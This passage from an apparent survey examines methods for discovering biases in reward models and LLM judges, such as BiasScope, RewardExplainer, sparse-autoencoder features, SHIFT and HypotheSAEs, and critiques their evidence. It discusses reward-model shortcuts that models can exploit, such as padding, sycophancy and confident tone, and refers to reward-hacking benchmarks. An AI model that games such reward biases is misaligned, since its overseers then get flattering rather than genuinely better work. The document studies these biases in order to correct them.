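where π is the probability that the explainer gives to a set, π₀ is the probability before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the explainer makes the successful mechanisms more likely and the failed ones less likely. After this training, it can explain a new pair without any edits.

For a reward model based on Llama 3, DPO training raised the share of mechanisms from a 4-billion-parameter explainer that passed both edits from 32.3% to 48.4%. The share was 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for a method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. Across three reward models and three explainers, the rate after DPO was between 38% and 48%, so more than half of the explanations still failed.

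Passing is also easier than it may seem, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. An edit that moved each score up or down at random would pass one time in four. An edit can also change more than the mechanism being tested. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the weaker response said both that cattle have wings or can fly and that they can't naturally fly. To test the mechanism of answering directly before giving context, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit made the response more direct, but it also supplied a clear correct answer.

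To find biases, He and colleagues ran the explainer on 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a mechanism only if it passed both edits and the reward model's preference differed from the human preference for that pair. GPT-5.5 grouped these into six mechanisms. He and colleagues illustrate them with a question about a model's expected accuracy, whose plain answer is "around 70%".

| Mechanism | Change to the plain answer |
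|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Repeats the same figure in other words |
| Polished prestige style | Uses more formal words, such as "anticipate" and "approximately" |
| Contextual mirroring | Restates the earlier accuracy that the user had given |
| Scope broadening | Mentions related measures that the user didn't ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Says that the user "should" expect this accuracy |
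| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence level of 80–90% |

The list of six mechanisms is based on few cases. If the reward model agreed with people on 80% of the pairs, for example, all six came from only ten pairs. The prompt for the first training stage also mentions unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, which correspond closely to three of the six mechanisms, although He and colleagues describe the search as free of predefined categories.

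For the retraining, GPT-4o added the mechanisms to the worse responses in existing preference data. The reward model was then trained on an equal mix of these pairs and ordinary ones, while a control model was trained on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table shows percentage accuracy on two bias benchmarks and on JudgeBench, which measures general ability.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
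|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | With mechanisms | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | With mechanisms | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
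| Skywork-V2-1.7B | With mechanisms | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The control, which used only ordinary pairs, accounts for 6.0 of the 8.5 points that RM-Mistral-7B gained on RewardHackBench. The mechanisms made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they added 4.4 points beyond the control, but they did almost nothing for Skywork. RM-Mistral-7B did slightly better with ordinary pairs in RewardHackBench's categories for surface features and style, even though these seem closest to padding and polish. The mechanisms helped more with faulty reasoning, sycophancy and off-topic answers. The gains on the last two could reflect the training on mirroring and scope broadening.

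### A set of failures is not yet a feature

An earlier method uses the reward model's output even more directly, at every word. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, published in July of that year, generate responses that a reward model scores wrongly. To find a bad response with a high score, they take a language model trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step it offers its five most likely next tokens, and the method picks the token v that maximises

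r(x, y + v) + α log π(v | x, y),

where x is the prompt, y is the text so far, and the second term keeps the text readable. To find good responses with low scores, they use a normally trained model and steer towards low rewards instead. Offering ten or more tokens exposed more failures among the bad responses, but the text became harder to read.

In tests on two datasets about harmful requests, this method found more good responses with wrongly low scores than random edits or edits to a fixed list of attributes did. For bad responses with high scores, the simpler methods did about as well.

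The output is a collection of texts, and it can be hard to tell what a given text shows. In one example, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers. Two responses from the dataset explain how and score 3.3 and 2.1. The generated response tells the user not to, in misspelled words with capitals scattered through them, and scores −1.2. Pathmanathan and Huang label it as a case of capitalised harmful words. But the misspellings could equally explain the low score, and so could the refusal, since the annotators had preferred a response that helped in this pair. Correcting only the capitals and scoring the text again would help show whether they caused the low score.

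Researchers can use a named feature to make predictions about texts that nobody has scored yet, then test those predictions with new edits. They can't do this with a set of failures until they work out what the failures have in common. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds failures but not the reasons for them.

Some reward model errors can be corrected using only a set of failures, without naming the features behind them. Pathmanathan and Huang generated failures for 5% of the training pairs, corrected the labels and retrained the reward model. The retrained model handled padding, repetition and misspellings better on average, but not capitals, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by less than two points. Other corrections need named features. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts only a reward model's final layer and determines which attributes matter for each new dataset,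 but people must define those attributes first. A search that produces named features could supply them.

### Features that cause no errors

A search guided by errors can miss features that change a decision without making it wrong. BiasScope discards every pair that the judge gets right, and its final test adds the feature only to the worse response. If a feature makes the judge less likely to prefer a response, this test would lower the error rate, and BiasScope would reject the feature even if the judge relied on it heavily. Adding the feature to the better response as well would detect such features.

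The problem is worse when no correct answer is available. An error-driven search couldn't have started in the loan and hiring tests, because nobody knew the correct decision for each applicant. Differences in values pose the same problem. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten open reward models and finds significant differences along several dimensions of human value, which it traces to the language models they started from. Such a difference can affect every score without producing anything a benchmark would count as a mistake.

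This limits one of BiasScope's conclusions. A separate run started the library with five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes. One round on three judges produced almost no social biases, and Lai and colleagues suggest that judges are largely unaffected by them. But if a judge used a name to choose between two equally good responses, the choice wouldn't be an error, and the search would never examine it.

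The papers partly address this objection. Lai and colleagues deliberately use objectively correct answers because subjective labels could introduce their own biases. Wang and colleagues replace the correct answer with an LLM judge's preference, which lets them search topics such as political opinion, but their search can't find a bias that the reward model and the judge share. RewardExplainer goes furthest, because its explainer learns from every difference in score and He and colleagues use the human labels only to select biases. When they left out that filter, they listed 15 general preferences of RM-Mistral-7B, including one for friendly, validating language that is absent from the six mechanisms.

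### Returning to the same bias

Feedback can also keep a search close to its first success. BiasScope is especially prone to this because it adds known biases to the responses and then has the teacher explain the errors. If padding misled the judge, the teacher may well describe the padding again under another name. The 14 biases for Qwen3-8B include several that describe a preference for answers that say more: length (which was in the library from the start), elaboration, explanation, information, educational value and educational bias.

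BiasScope relies on its merging step to prevent repetition, but near-duplicates evidently still get through. He et al. report that only 0.9% of the mechanisms proposed for the same pair of responses were close in meaning. This shows little repetition within one explanation, but the explainer could still give the same three reasons for every pair. Wang et al. group similar candidates in each round and keep several lines of search going, which probably protects better against repetition.

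Some repetition may be accurate. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models without an automatic search. It found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence remained after years of work on them. It also found biases related to answer order and to the styles of particular language models.

A search that stops finding new biases in one dataset may only have exhausted that dataset. Lai and colleagues point out that their search slows down by itself, with the four rounds for Qwen3-8B adding nine, four, one and no biases. They read this as a sign that the judge has few left to discover, but their own test of dataset size suggests otherwise. A single round found 12 biases for Mistral-7B on a quarter of RM-Bench, a larger set of response pairs, and 27 on the whole set, though some of the extra ones are probably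 duplicates or chance results.

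## Decomposing a model's activations into sparse features

A proposer can't test a feature it never names, and a search guided by errors misses features that don't cause errors. Starting inside the target model could avoid both limits. Researchers first learn a large set of recurring patterns in the model's activations, without deciding in advance what any of them should mean. They then name the patterns and look for those that drive a particular behaviour. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) argues for this order. Earlier methods for analysing a model's finer parts needed data that already isolated the behaviour, so researchers had to know what they were looking for before they began.

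Single neurons are the most obvious parts of a model to examine, but they are hard to describe. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that one neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a different but overlapping combination of neurons for each concept, which researchers call superposition.

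### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. French text sets their activations to (0.8, 0.6), and legal language sets them to (0.8, −0.6). Both concepts set the first neuron to 0.8, so we can't tell them apart from that neuron alone, but we can from the combination of both activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such combinations from examples.

Given a vector of activations x, the SAE's encoder computes

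z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each number zᵢ is the activation of one SAE feature, and the i-th column of W_dec is that feature's direction, usually with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts the weights W and the biases b to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so most stay at zero for any given text, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

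In the toy layer, an SAE could use the two concepts as its directions and compute

z₁ = ReLU(x₁/1.6 + x₂/1.2) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁/1.6 − x₂/1.2).

French text then gives z = (1, 0) and legal language gives (0, 1). A French contract, with activations (1.6, 0), gives (1, 1). All three reconstructions are exact. If the SAE had used the neurons as features, French text would have needed the values 0.8 and 0.6, for a penalty of 1.4λ instead of λ. The loss therefore favours using the two concepts as features, as long as they rarely occur together. A third concept could share the same neurons. If cooking sets them to (−1, 0), z₃ = ReLU(−x₁) detects it while the other two features stay at zero. This is why an SAE has more features than the vector has numbers, and Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many.

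An SAE feature is a direction in the model's activation space, with a number for how strongly it is active on a given input. It is a feature in the ordinary sense, a describable property of the input, if someone can find a description that fits it.

The loss doesn't guarantee that the learned directions are the ones the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common ones. If SAEs trained on real models behave the same way, they will tend to miss a shortcut that the model uses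 only occasionally.

### Giving a feature a name

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 read texts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 and describe what the texts had in common. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new texts, then correlating the predictions with the true activations. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more.

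Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted this method to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025, first posted in October 2024). They ran 10 million tokens of text through the target model and recorded where each SAE feature was active. Llama 3.1 70B then read 40 short extracts for each feature, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote a description. At their prices, a million descriptions would cost about $200.

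They also replaced the scoring with simpler tests. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a good description should mainly help a reader tell where it is active. In *detection*, a language model uses the description to decide which of several texts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it decides whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature. A description that names the right words but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

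If the describing model is given only the extracts with the strongest activations, its description tends to be precise but doesn't cover the weaker ones. If it is given extracts from the whole range, the description may be too vague to be useful.

In a project for the autumn 2025 SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the automatic descriptions of 50 SAE features in Gemma-2-2B by hand and rejected 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input although the feature was about the model's next word, three were hard to read, and two were false. One of the rejected descriptions was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

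The scores may also reward the wrong qualities. On 27 features, descriptions by human experts averaged 67.6%, against 83.8% for the automatic ones. For one feature, the automatic description "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while a human description that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the extra detail leads the scoring model to make mistakes. They judged the human descriptions better by their own criteria, so this is only weak evidence against the scores. It does suggest that a description can score highly because it is easy to apply, even if it is incomplete.

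### Descriptions based on the output

Activating texts show when a feature is active, but finding biases also requires knowing how the feature affects the model's answers. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple property in common.

In January 2025, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues tested how well descriptions of features match the features' effects on a model's output, in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They amplified a feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A language model read the description of the first feature and chose which of the three sets of texts it matched, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Descriptions based on texts that activate the feature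 generally did worse than descriptions based on the model's output.

They used two methods to describe the output. The first multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix W_U, which the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v),

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The tokens with the highest scores in w are those that the feature promotes most directly. The second method amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a description. Neither method requires a search through millions of tokens for activating texts.

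One feature was active mainly in sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it produced words about war. Together, these two observations suggest that it promotes "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would show alone. Descriptions based on both activating texts and output tokens generally did best on both kinds of test. But for features in the model's MLP layers, output scores reached only about 45 to 50%, so even good methods often fail to describe what these features do.

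Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, the output description either was more general or added a different aspect. The comparison covered only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among SAE features as a whole.

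### Estimating each feature's effect

A large SAE has far more features than anyone could read about, so the next step is to select those that affect a given behaviour. Marks and colleagues first choose a number m that measures the behaviour, such as the log-odds that a classifier answers "nurse". The effect of a feature on one input is the change in m when the feature's activation f is set to zero and the rest of the model runs as usual:

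effect = m(with f = 0) − m(original).

Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for every feature. Marks and colleagues estimate it from the slope of m instead:

effect ≈ −f × ∂m/∂f.

If a feature has an activation of 2 and the log-odds rise by 0.3 per unit of activation, removing the feature should lower the log-odds by about 0.6. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives this slope for every feature at once.

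The estimate is wrong when the slope changes between f = 2 and f = 0. If m were equal to f², the slope at f = 2 would be 4 and the estimated effect −8, although the true effect is −4. Using the average slope between 2 and 0, which is 2, gives the correct effect. Marks and colleagues therefore average the slope over ten points. This takes more computation but improved the estimates for early layers, where using a single slope had given estimates that were too low.

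They tried this on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model from 2023. Fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat biased against neurons, because some of the components are *error terms*, which contain whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Each error term can contain a lot of information that nobody has described.

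### SHIFT and the profession-and-gender experiment

Marks and colleagues then used the selected features to remove a shortcut from a classifier. Their method, SHIFT, has three main steps:

1. Estimate which SAE features contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero whenever the classifier runs.

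An optional fourth step retrains the classifier on the same data with those features still switched off.

The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could reach perfect accuracy using gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Step 1 selected 67 features. Marks and colleagues looked at the texts that activated each one and the tokens it affected, and judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many of the 55 promoted words associated with women.

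In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "woman". A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% on this measure.

| Method | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 SAE features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
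| Removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first two columns also show where the errors were. Let a be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. A correct answer matches the person's gender in the a groups and contradicts it in the b groups. Since the groups are equally large,

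profession = (a + b)/2 and gender = (a + 1 − b)/2.

For the original classifier, this gives an accuracy of 99.3% when gender pointed to the correct profession (a) and 24.5% when it didn't (b). After SHIFT, a fell to 92.5% and b rose to 84.5%. Retraining raised them to 95.1% and 91.1%.

The method can't work without human judgement at step 2. The training labels fit "professor or nurse" and "man or woman" equally well, so only a person can say which distinction is intended. If the task had been to predict gender, the same 67 features would have been on the list, and the person should have kept the ones about women. SHIFT doesn't require anyone to suspect gender beforehand, but someone has to recognise it when reading the features. Marks and colleagues read the features themselves, knowing that gender was the planted shortcut, so their job was easier than looking for an unknown one.

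Later work automated this step. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model as the judge. The scores with and without its judgements correlated at 0.81, largely because it approved most of the features that an earlier selection step had already picked out. That step used information about the shortcut. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, drops the judge and selects features with a probe trained to predict gender. Its score is

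(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

With the figures for SHIFT before retraining, this would be (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The benchmark measures how cleanly an SAE separates gender from profession, but it can't measure discovery because someone has already named gender and labelled the data for it.

There may also be a much simpler way to improve the classifier. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) rescales a model's representations before training a linear classifier on them, so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. This reduced reliance on shortcuts in several benchmarks without requiring anyone to know what the shortcuts were. But whitening doesn't identify the shortcuts, so it can't replace SHIFT for someone who wants to know what the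 classifier had learned.

### Agents that test rival descriptions

Some researchers use agents, language models that can run a series of experiments, to describe features. By 2024, such agents were already describing neurons in vision models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) presents InterpAgent, which keeps several competing descriptions of each SAE feature. To test a description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 similar texts that shouldn't, runs them through the target model, and scores the description on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing. It then revises the descriptions based on their failures.

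The agent can correct mistaken descriptions. One feature in a Gemma-2 model was initially described as "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". All four revisions identified informal French phrasing, which the first description had missed. For another feature, descriptions about code and about medical research did almost equally well, so the agent reported that the feature has more than one meaning instead of giving it a single description.

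The overall results are weak evidence that revising a feature's description improves it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description beat the initial one for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But each initial description was compared with four revisions. If all five were equally good, one of the revisions would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are therefore close to chance, and with GPT-4o mini the initial description won almost twice as often as expected by chance. A direct comparison between the initial description and the final one, on new texts, would show whether the revisions help.

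Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent with Claude Haiku 4.5. Its descriptions averaged 81.6% on their 27 features, slightly below the 83.8% for ordinary automatic descriptions. The agent could amplify features to see their effect on the output but rarely did, because the scores depend only on the input. In one run it made 45 attempts at rewording a description to gain 2 percentage points, without investigating the feature further. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, thousands of times the price that Paulo and colleagues give for a single description.

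InterpAgent can also search for features, but it needs labeled groups of prompts, such as Spanish and other languages. It tests which SAE features are more active in one group, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false discoveries. A person still has to choose which groups to compare, so this search finds features associated with a known distinction.

### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

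Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, question whether an SAE is necessary. They describe it as a lossy database that compresses a huge number of activations into a fixed set of directions and loses whatever was rare. Their agent, HARP, released in July 2026, instead stores the original activations with their surrounding text. It has 26 million of them, from about 3,900 documents.

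To interpret a new activation vector a, HARP retrieves the stored vectors most similar to it, reads their texts and guesses a common theme, such as music. It averages the vectors that fit the theme to get a direction u of length 1, then removes that direction:

a′ = a − (a · u)u.

A new search with a′ shows whether the theme has gone and what else the vector contains.

The table compares HARP with an SAE and with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activation vectors. All the tests used versions of Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model. AUC is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

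| Test | SAE | Activation oracle | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a given concept (AUC) | 0.704 | 0.877 | 0.892 |
| The same, against closely related texts only (AUC) | 0.693 | 0.756 | 0.856 |
| Finding a secret word that the model hints at | 51% | 80% | 73% |
| Finding which gender the model assumes for the user | 72% | 91% | 94% |

The SAE came last in every test, although this may be partly because its features were poorly described. The concepts in the detection test were automatic descriptions of SAE features, and the example texts matched those descriptions. If a description was wrong, the feature would fail the test even if it tracked something else perfectly. In the gender test, the SAE did no better than chance until the researchers discarded every description that didn't mention gender, which they could do only because they already knew what to look for.

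HARP also depends on what its database contains. It did poorly on summaries of bills from the US Congress until Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal documents. They present this fix as an advantage, since an SAE would need retraining, but someone must first notice the gap. Only one of these tests, a steering test, might show that the model relies on the concepts HARP finds. In that test, adding HARP's directions to the activations produced the intended topic more often than adding the SAE's did.

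Other comparisons mostly favour simple methods too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on altered versions, for example in another language. Plain logistic regression on the activations held up better than classifiers based on an SAE feature. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model towards a topic, SAEs did much worse than asking for the topic in the prompt.

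Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because it relied on poor automatically generated feature names. They matched features to user-assigned tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept the best 50 matches for each forum. With these names and a separate steering strength for each feature, steering came close to LoRA, a light form of retraining, but stayed behind prompting. Some of the gain probably came from easier topics, because prompting also scored higher on the new names than on the old ones. LoRA didn't have this advantage because its score came from the original benchmark. Still, the results support the view that bad names account for part of the SAEs' poor record.

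Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with SAEs that had parts fixed at or near random values. On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their automatic descriptions, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's answers, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A good score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. The comparison doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing, because one of the partly random versions still had a lot of room to learn. Training could turn each of its directions by up to 37 degrees from its starting point.

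SAE features may also predict a model's mistakes without causing them. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov et al., October 2026) studied multiple-choice questions with two small models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B. Classifiers based on SAE features predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of about 0.72. The team then changed the activations of 55 promising features, one feature at a time. In 41,280 such changes within the text of the questions and options, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. Changes to the selected features corrected 0.19% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for random features.

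Before selecting the 55 features, Nourbakhsh and colleagues screened out any that depended strongly on the letter of the correct option, the order of the options, the wording of the prompt or the topic. They were looking for the causes of errors in knowledge or reasoning, and regarded these dependencies as contamination. Someone searching for shortcuts would test the discarded features first, since a feature that follows the option letter could well cause a position bias.

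## Predicting a model's choices from features of the text

Outsiders can collect the texts a proprietary model judges and the choices it makes, learn readable features from the texts alone, and test which ones predict the choices. This is possible even though they can't train an SAE on the model's activations, and it works for any judge, including a human. It doesn't require edited inputs, correct answers, or a proposer to suggest the right feature in advance. The evidence is weaker, though, because a feature can predict a choice without affecting it.

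### From a collection of texts to named features

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, presented a method of this kind called HypotheSAEs in February 2025. They designed it for social scientists who want to know, for example, which features of a headline predict clicks. An LLM judge's choices can take the place of the clicks. The method has three steps:

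1. An embedding model turns each text into 1,536 numbers, and an SAE rewrites these as a few active features. This SAE has no penalty on active features. It simply keeps the k largest activations for each text and sets the rest to zero.
2. A Lasso regression, whose penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, predicts the outcome from the features. The researchers adjust the penalty until the number of features they want, 20 in the main tests, keep a weight.
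3. GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and names what distinguishes them. It does this three times, and the method keeps the name that best separates other strong and weak examples.

In data from the website Upworthy, headlines that mention being surprised or shocked got more clicks, and headlines that ask the reader a question got fewer. GPT-4o-mini then applied the feature names to new texts from three datasets of headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches. Of the 60 names from HypotheSAEs, 45 significantly predicted the outcome, compared with 20 of 60 hypotheses from HypoGeniC, a method in which a language model proposes hypotheses after reading labelled examples. The comparison somewhat favours HypotheSAEs because HypoGeniC was disadvantaged by using GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC's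 hypotheses predicted ratings slightly better, but some nearly restated the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience".

The method is also cheap and cost $1.29 to run on 114,000 excerpts from the speeches. HypoGeniC cost $11.02 for 20,000 of them, because a language model has to check its hypotheses against the training texts one by one.

### Why a faithful name also predicts

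The regression selects features by their activations, but the method's user gets only the features' names. Movva and colleagues prove that a name that matches its feature closely enough predicts the outcome nearly as well as the feature does.

Let Z = 1 if the feature is active on a text, and Ẑ = 1 if the name applies to the text. Let Y be the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The predictive strength of the feature is the gap

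S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|,

where E is the average, and S(Ẑ) is the same gap for the name. Precision P is the share of texts fitting the name that also activate the feature. Recall R is the share of texts activating the feature that also fit the name. With ε = 1 − min(P, R) and p the smaller of Pr(Z = 0) and Pr(Ẑ = 0), the proposition states that

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ ε/p.

To see why, compare the texts that fit the name with the texts that activate the feature. Most texts belong to both groups, and these have some average outcome a. The two groups differ most if every other text that fits the name has outcome 1 and every other text that activates the feature has outcome 0. The difference between their averages is then

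[Pa + (1 − P)] − Ra = (P − R)a + 1 − P.

Since a lies between 0 and 1, this is at most 1 − R if P is larger than R, and at most 1 − P otherwise. Either way it is at most ε.

The same reasoning applies to the texts that don't fit the name and those that don't activate the feature. The mismatched texts are the same as before, but these groups are usually much larger, so their averages differ by at most ε(1 − p)/p. Adding the two limits gives ε/p.

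Suppose the feature and its name each cover 10% of the texts, and the name matches the feature with precision and recall of 0.95. Their gaps can then differ by at most 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, so if the feature's gap is 0.30, the name's gap is at least 0.24.

Real names are less faithful. On restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each of 20 features, and the best ones had a median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.79. With an F1 score of 0.79, the limit would be at least 0.23 for a feature this common. Only one of the 15 significant names for headlines had a gap that large, and the other gaps were 0.16 or less. The proposition therefore explains why the method can work but guarantees little about most of the method's findings, so the test on new texts matters.

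The experiments support the general idea that more faithful names predict ratings better. For 17 of the 20 restaurant features, the most faithful of the ten names predicted ratings better than the least faithful one. For one feature, the name "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" predicted ratings much better than a vaguer name about managers responding to complaints, which had almost no predictive power.

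### Features of the difference between two responses

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (October 2025) adapted the method to preference data, in which someone has chosen between two responses to a prompt. They subtracted the embedding of response B from that of response A and trained the SAE on these differences. A feature for emojis, for example, is then positive if A has more of them, negative if B does, and zero if the two don't differ in emojis. An ordinary SAE sets negative activations to zero, so it tended to learn each concept twice, once for each response. Movva and colleagues therefore removed that step. They used only 32 features, of which about four are active for a given pair.

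Across seven datasets of human choices, the features predicted the choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. In one dataset, LMArena, where users vote on anonymous chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. The refusals were often correct, and the users preferred the unsafe alternative.

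To test how these votes affect a model, Movva and colleagues reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original votes and 25% for guessing. They can't be sure that the features caused the human choices, but they point out that a model can learn a feature from the data whether or not it did.

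### What LLM judges prefer

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (March 2026), Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith used LLM judges instead of human annotators. They combined three preference datasets into 27,734 pairs of responses, excluding prompts with an objectively correct answer because correctness would dominate the choice. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, each judged every pair. The judges agreed with the human choices 68 to 71% of the time and with each other about 82% of the time.

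GPT-5.1 names each feature after reading the five pairs with the largest activations. GPT-5-mini then picks which response better fits the name in each of 100 other pairs with large activations. A feature counts as interpretable if these choices match the sign of the activation significantly more often than chance, after a Bonferroni correction. Eighteen of the SAE's 32 features passed this test.

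For each feature, Wedgwood and colleagues take the pairs in which it is active and fit

Pr(response 1 wins) = σ(α + βD + γx),

where D is 1 if response 1 has more of the feature and 0 if response 2 does, x is the difference in length, and σ is the logistic function. The length-controlled change in win rate is the average of

σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx).

If a response wins 52.5% of the time when it has a feature and 47.5% when the other response has it, the change in win rate is 5 points. Wedgwood and colleagues write that this measure holds the other features constant, but the formula controls only for length. The same effect may therefore appear under several features that tend to occur together, such as refusals and remarks about an AI's limitations.

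The judges were less willing than people to reward compliance with risky requests. When a response fulfilled an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing, the change in its win rate was about 6 points lower with GPT-5.1 and Claude as judges than with people. Claude was the only judge to penalise responses that state a personal view without a disclaimer about being an AI.

Other differences are less obvious. All three judges favoured responses about concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people leaned towards ones about flexibility and accepting uncertainty. Both people and judges preferred responses about emotions and empathy to ones about personal growth and resilience, but the judges' preference was at least 7 points stronger. A typical feature is active in about 3,500 pairs, so the difference between a judge and people has a standard error of nearly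 2 points, and gaps of 6 or 7 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI's own models 12 points more often than people did. The feature for harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI response. Wedgwood and colleagues think this probably explains part of the gap, but they don't report how often the feature is active in other pairs, so it's hard to tell whether a quarter is unusual.

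A further test used 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments giving legal or academic advice. GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal comments on academic questions, and on legal ones it was more wary of lawsuits and surveillance equipment than Reddit users were. But it agreed with the users only about 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. GPT-5.1 may prefer the less popular comment in most pairs, or the labels may have been reversed by mistake, which would turn the 70% agreement seen in the main dataset into 30%. Wedgwood and colleagues don't discuss this second possibility, so the Reddit results need checking before anyone relies on them.

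### Readable features and predictive features

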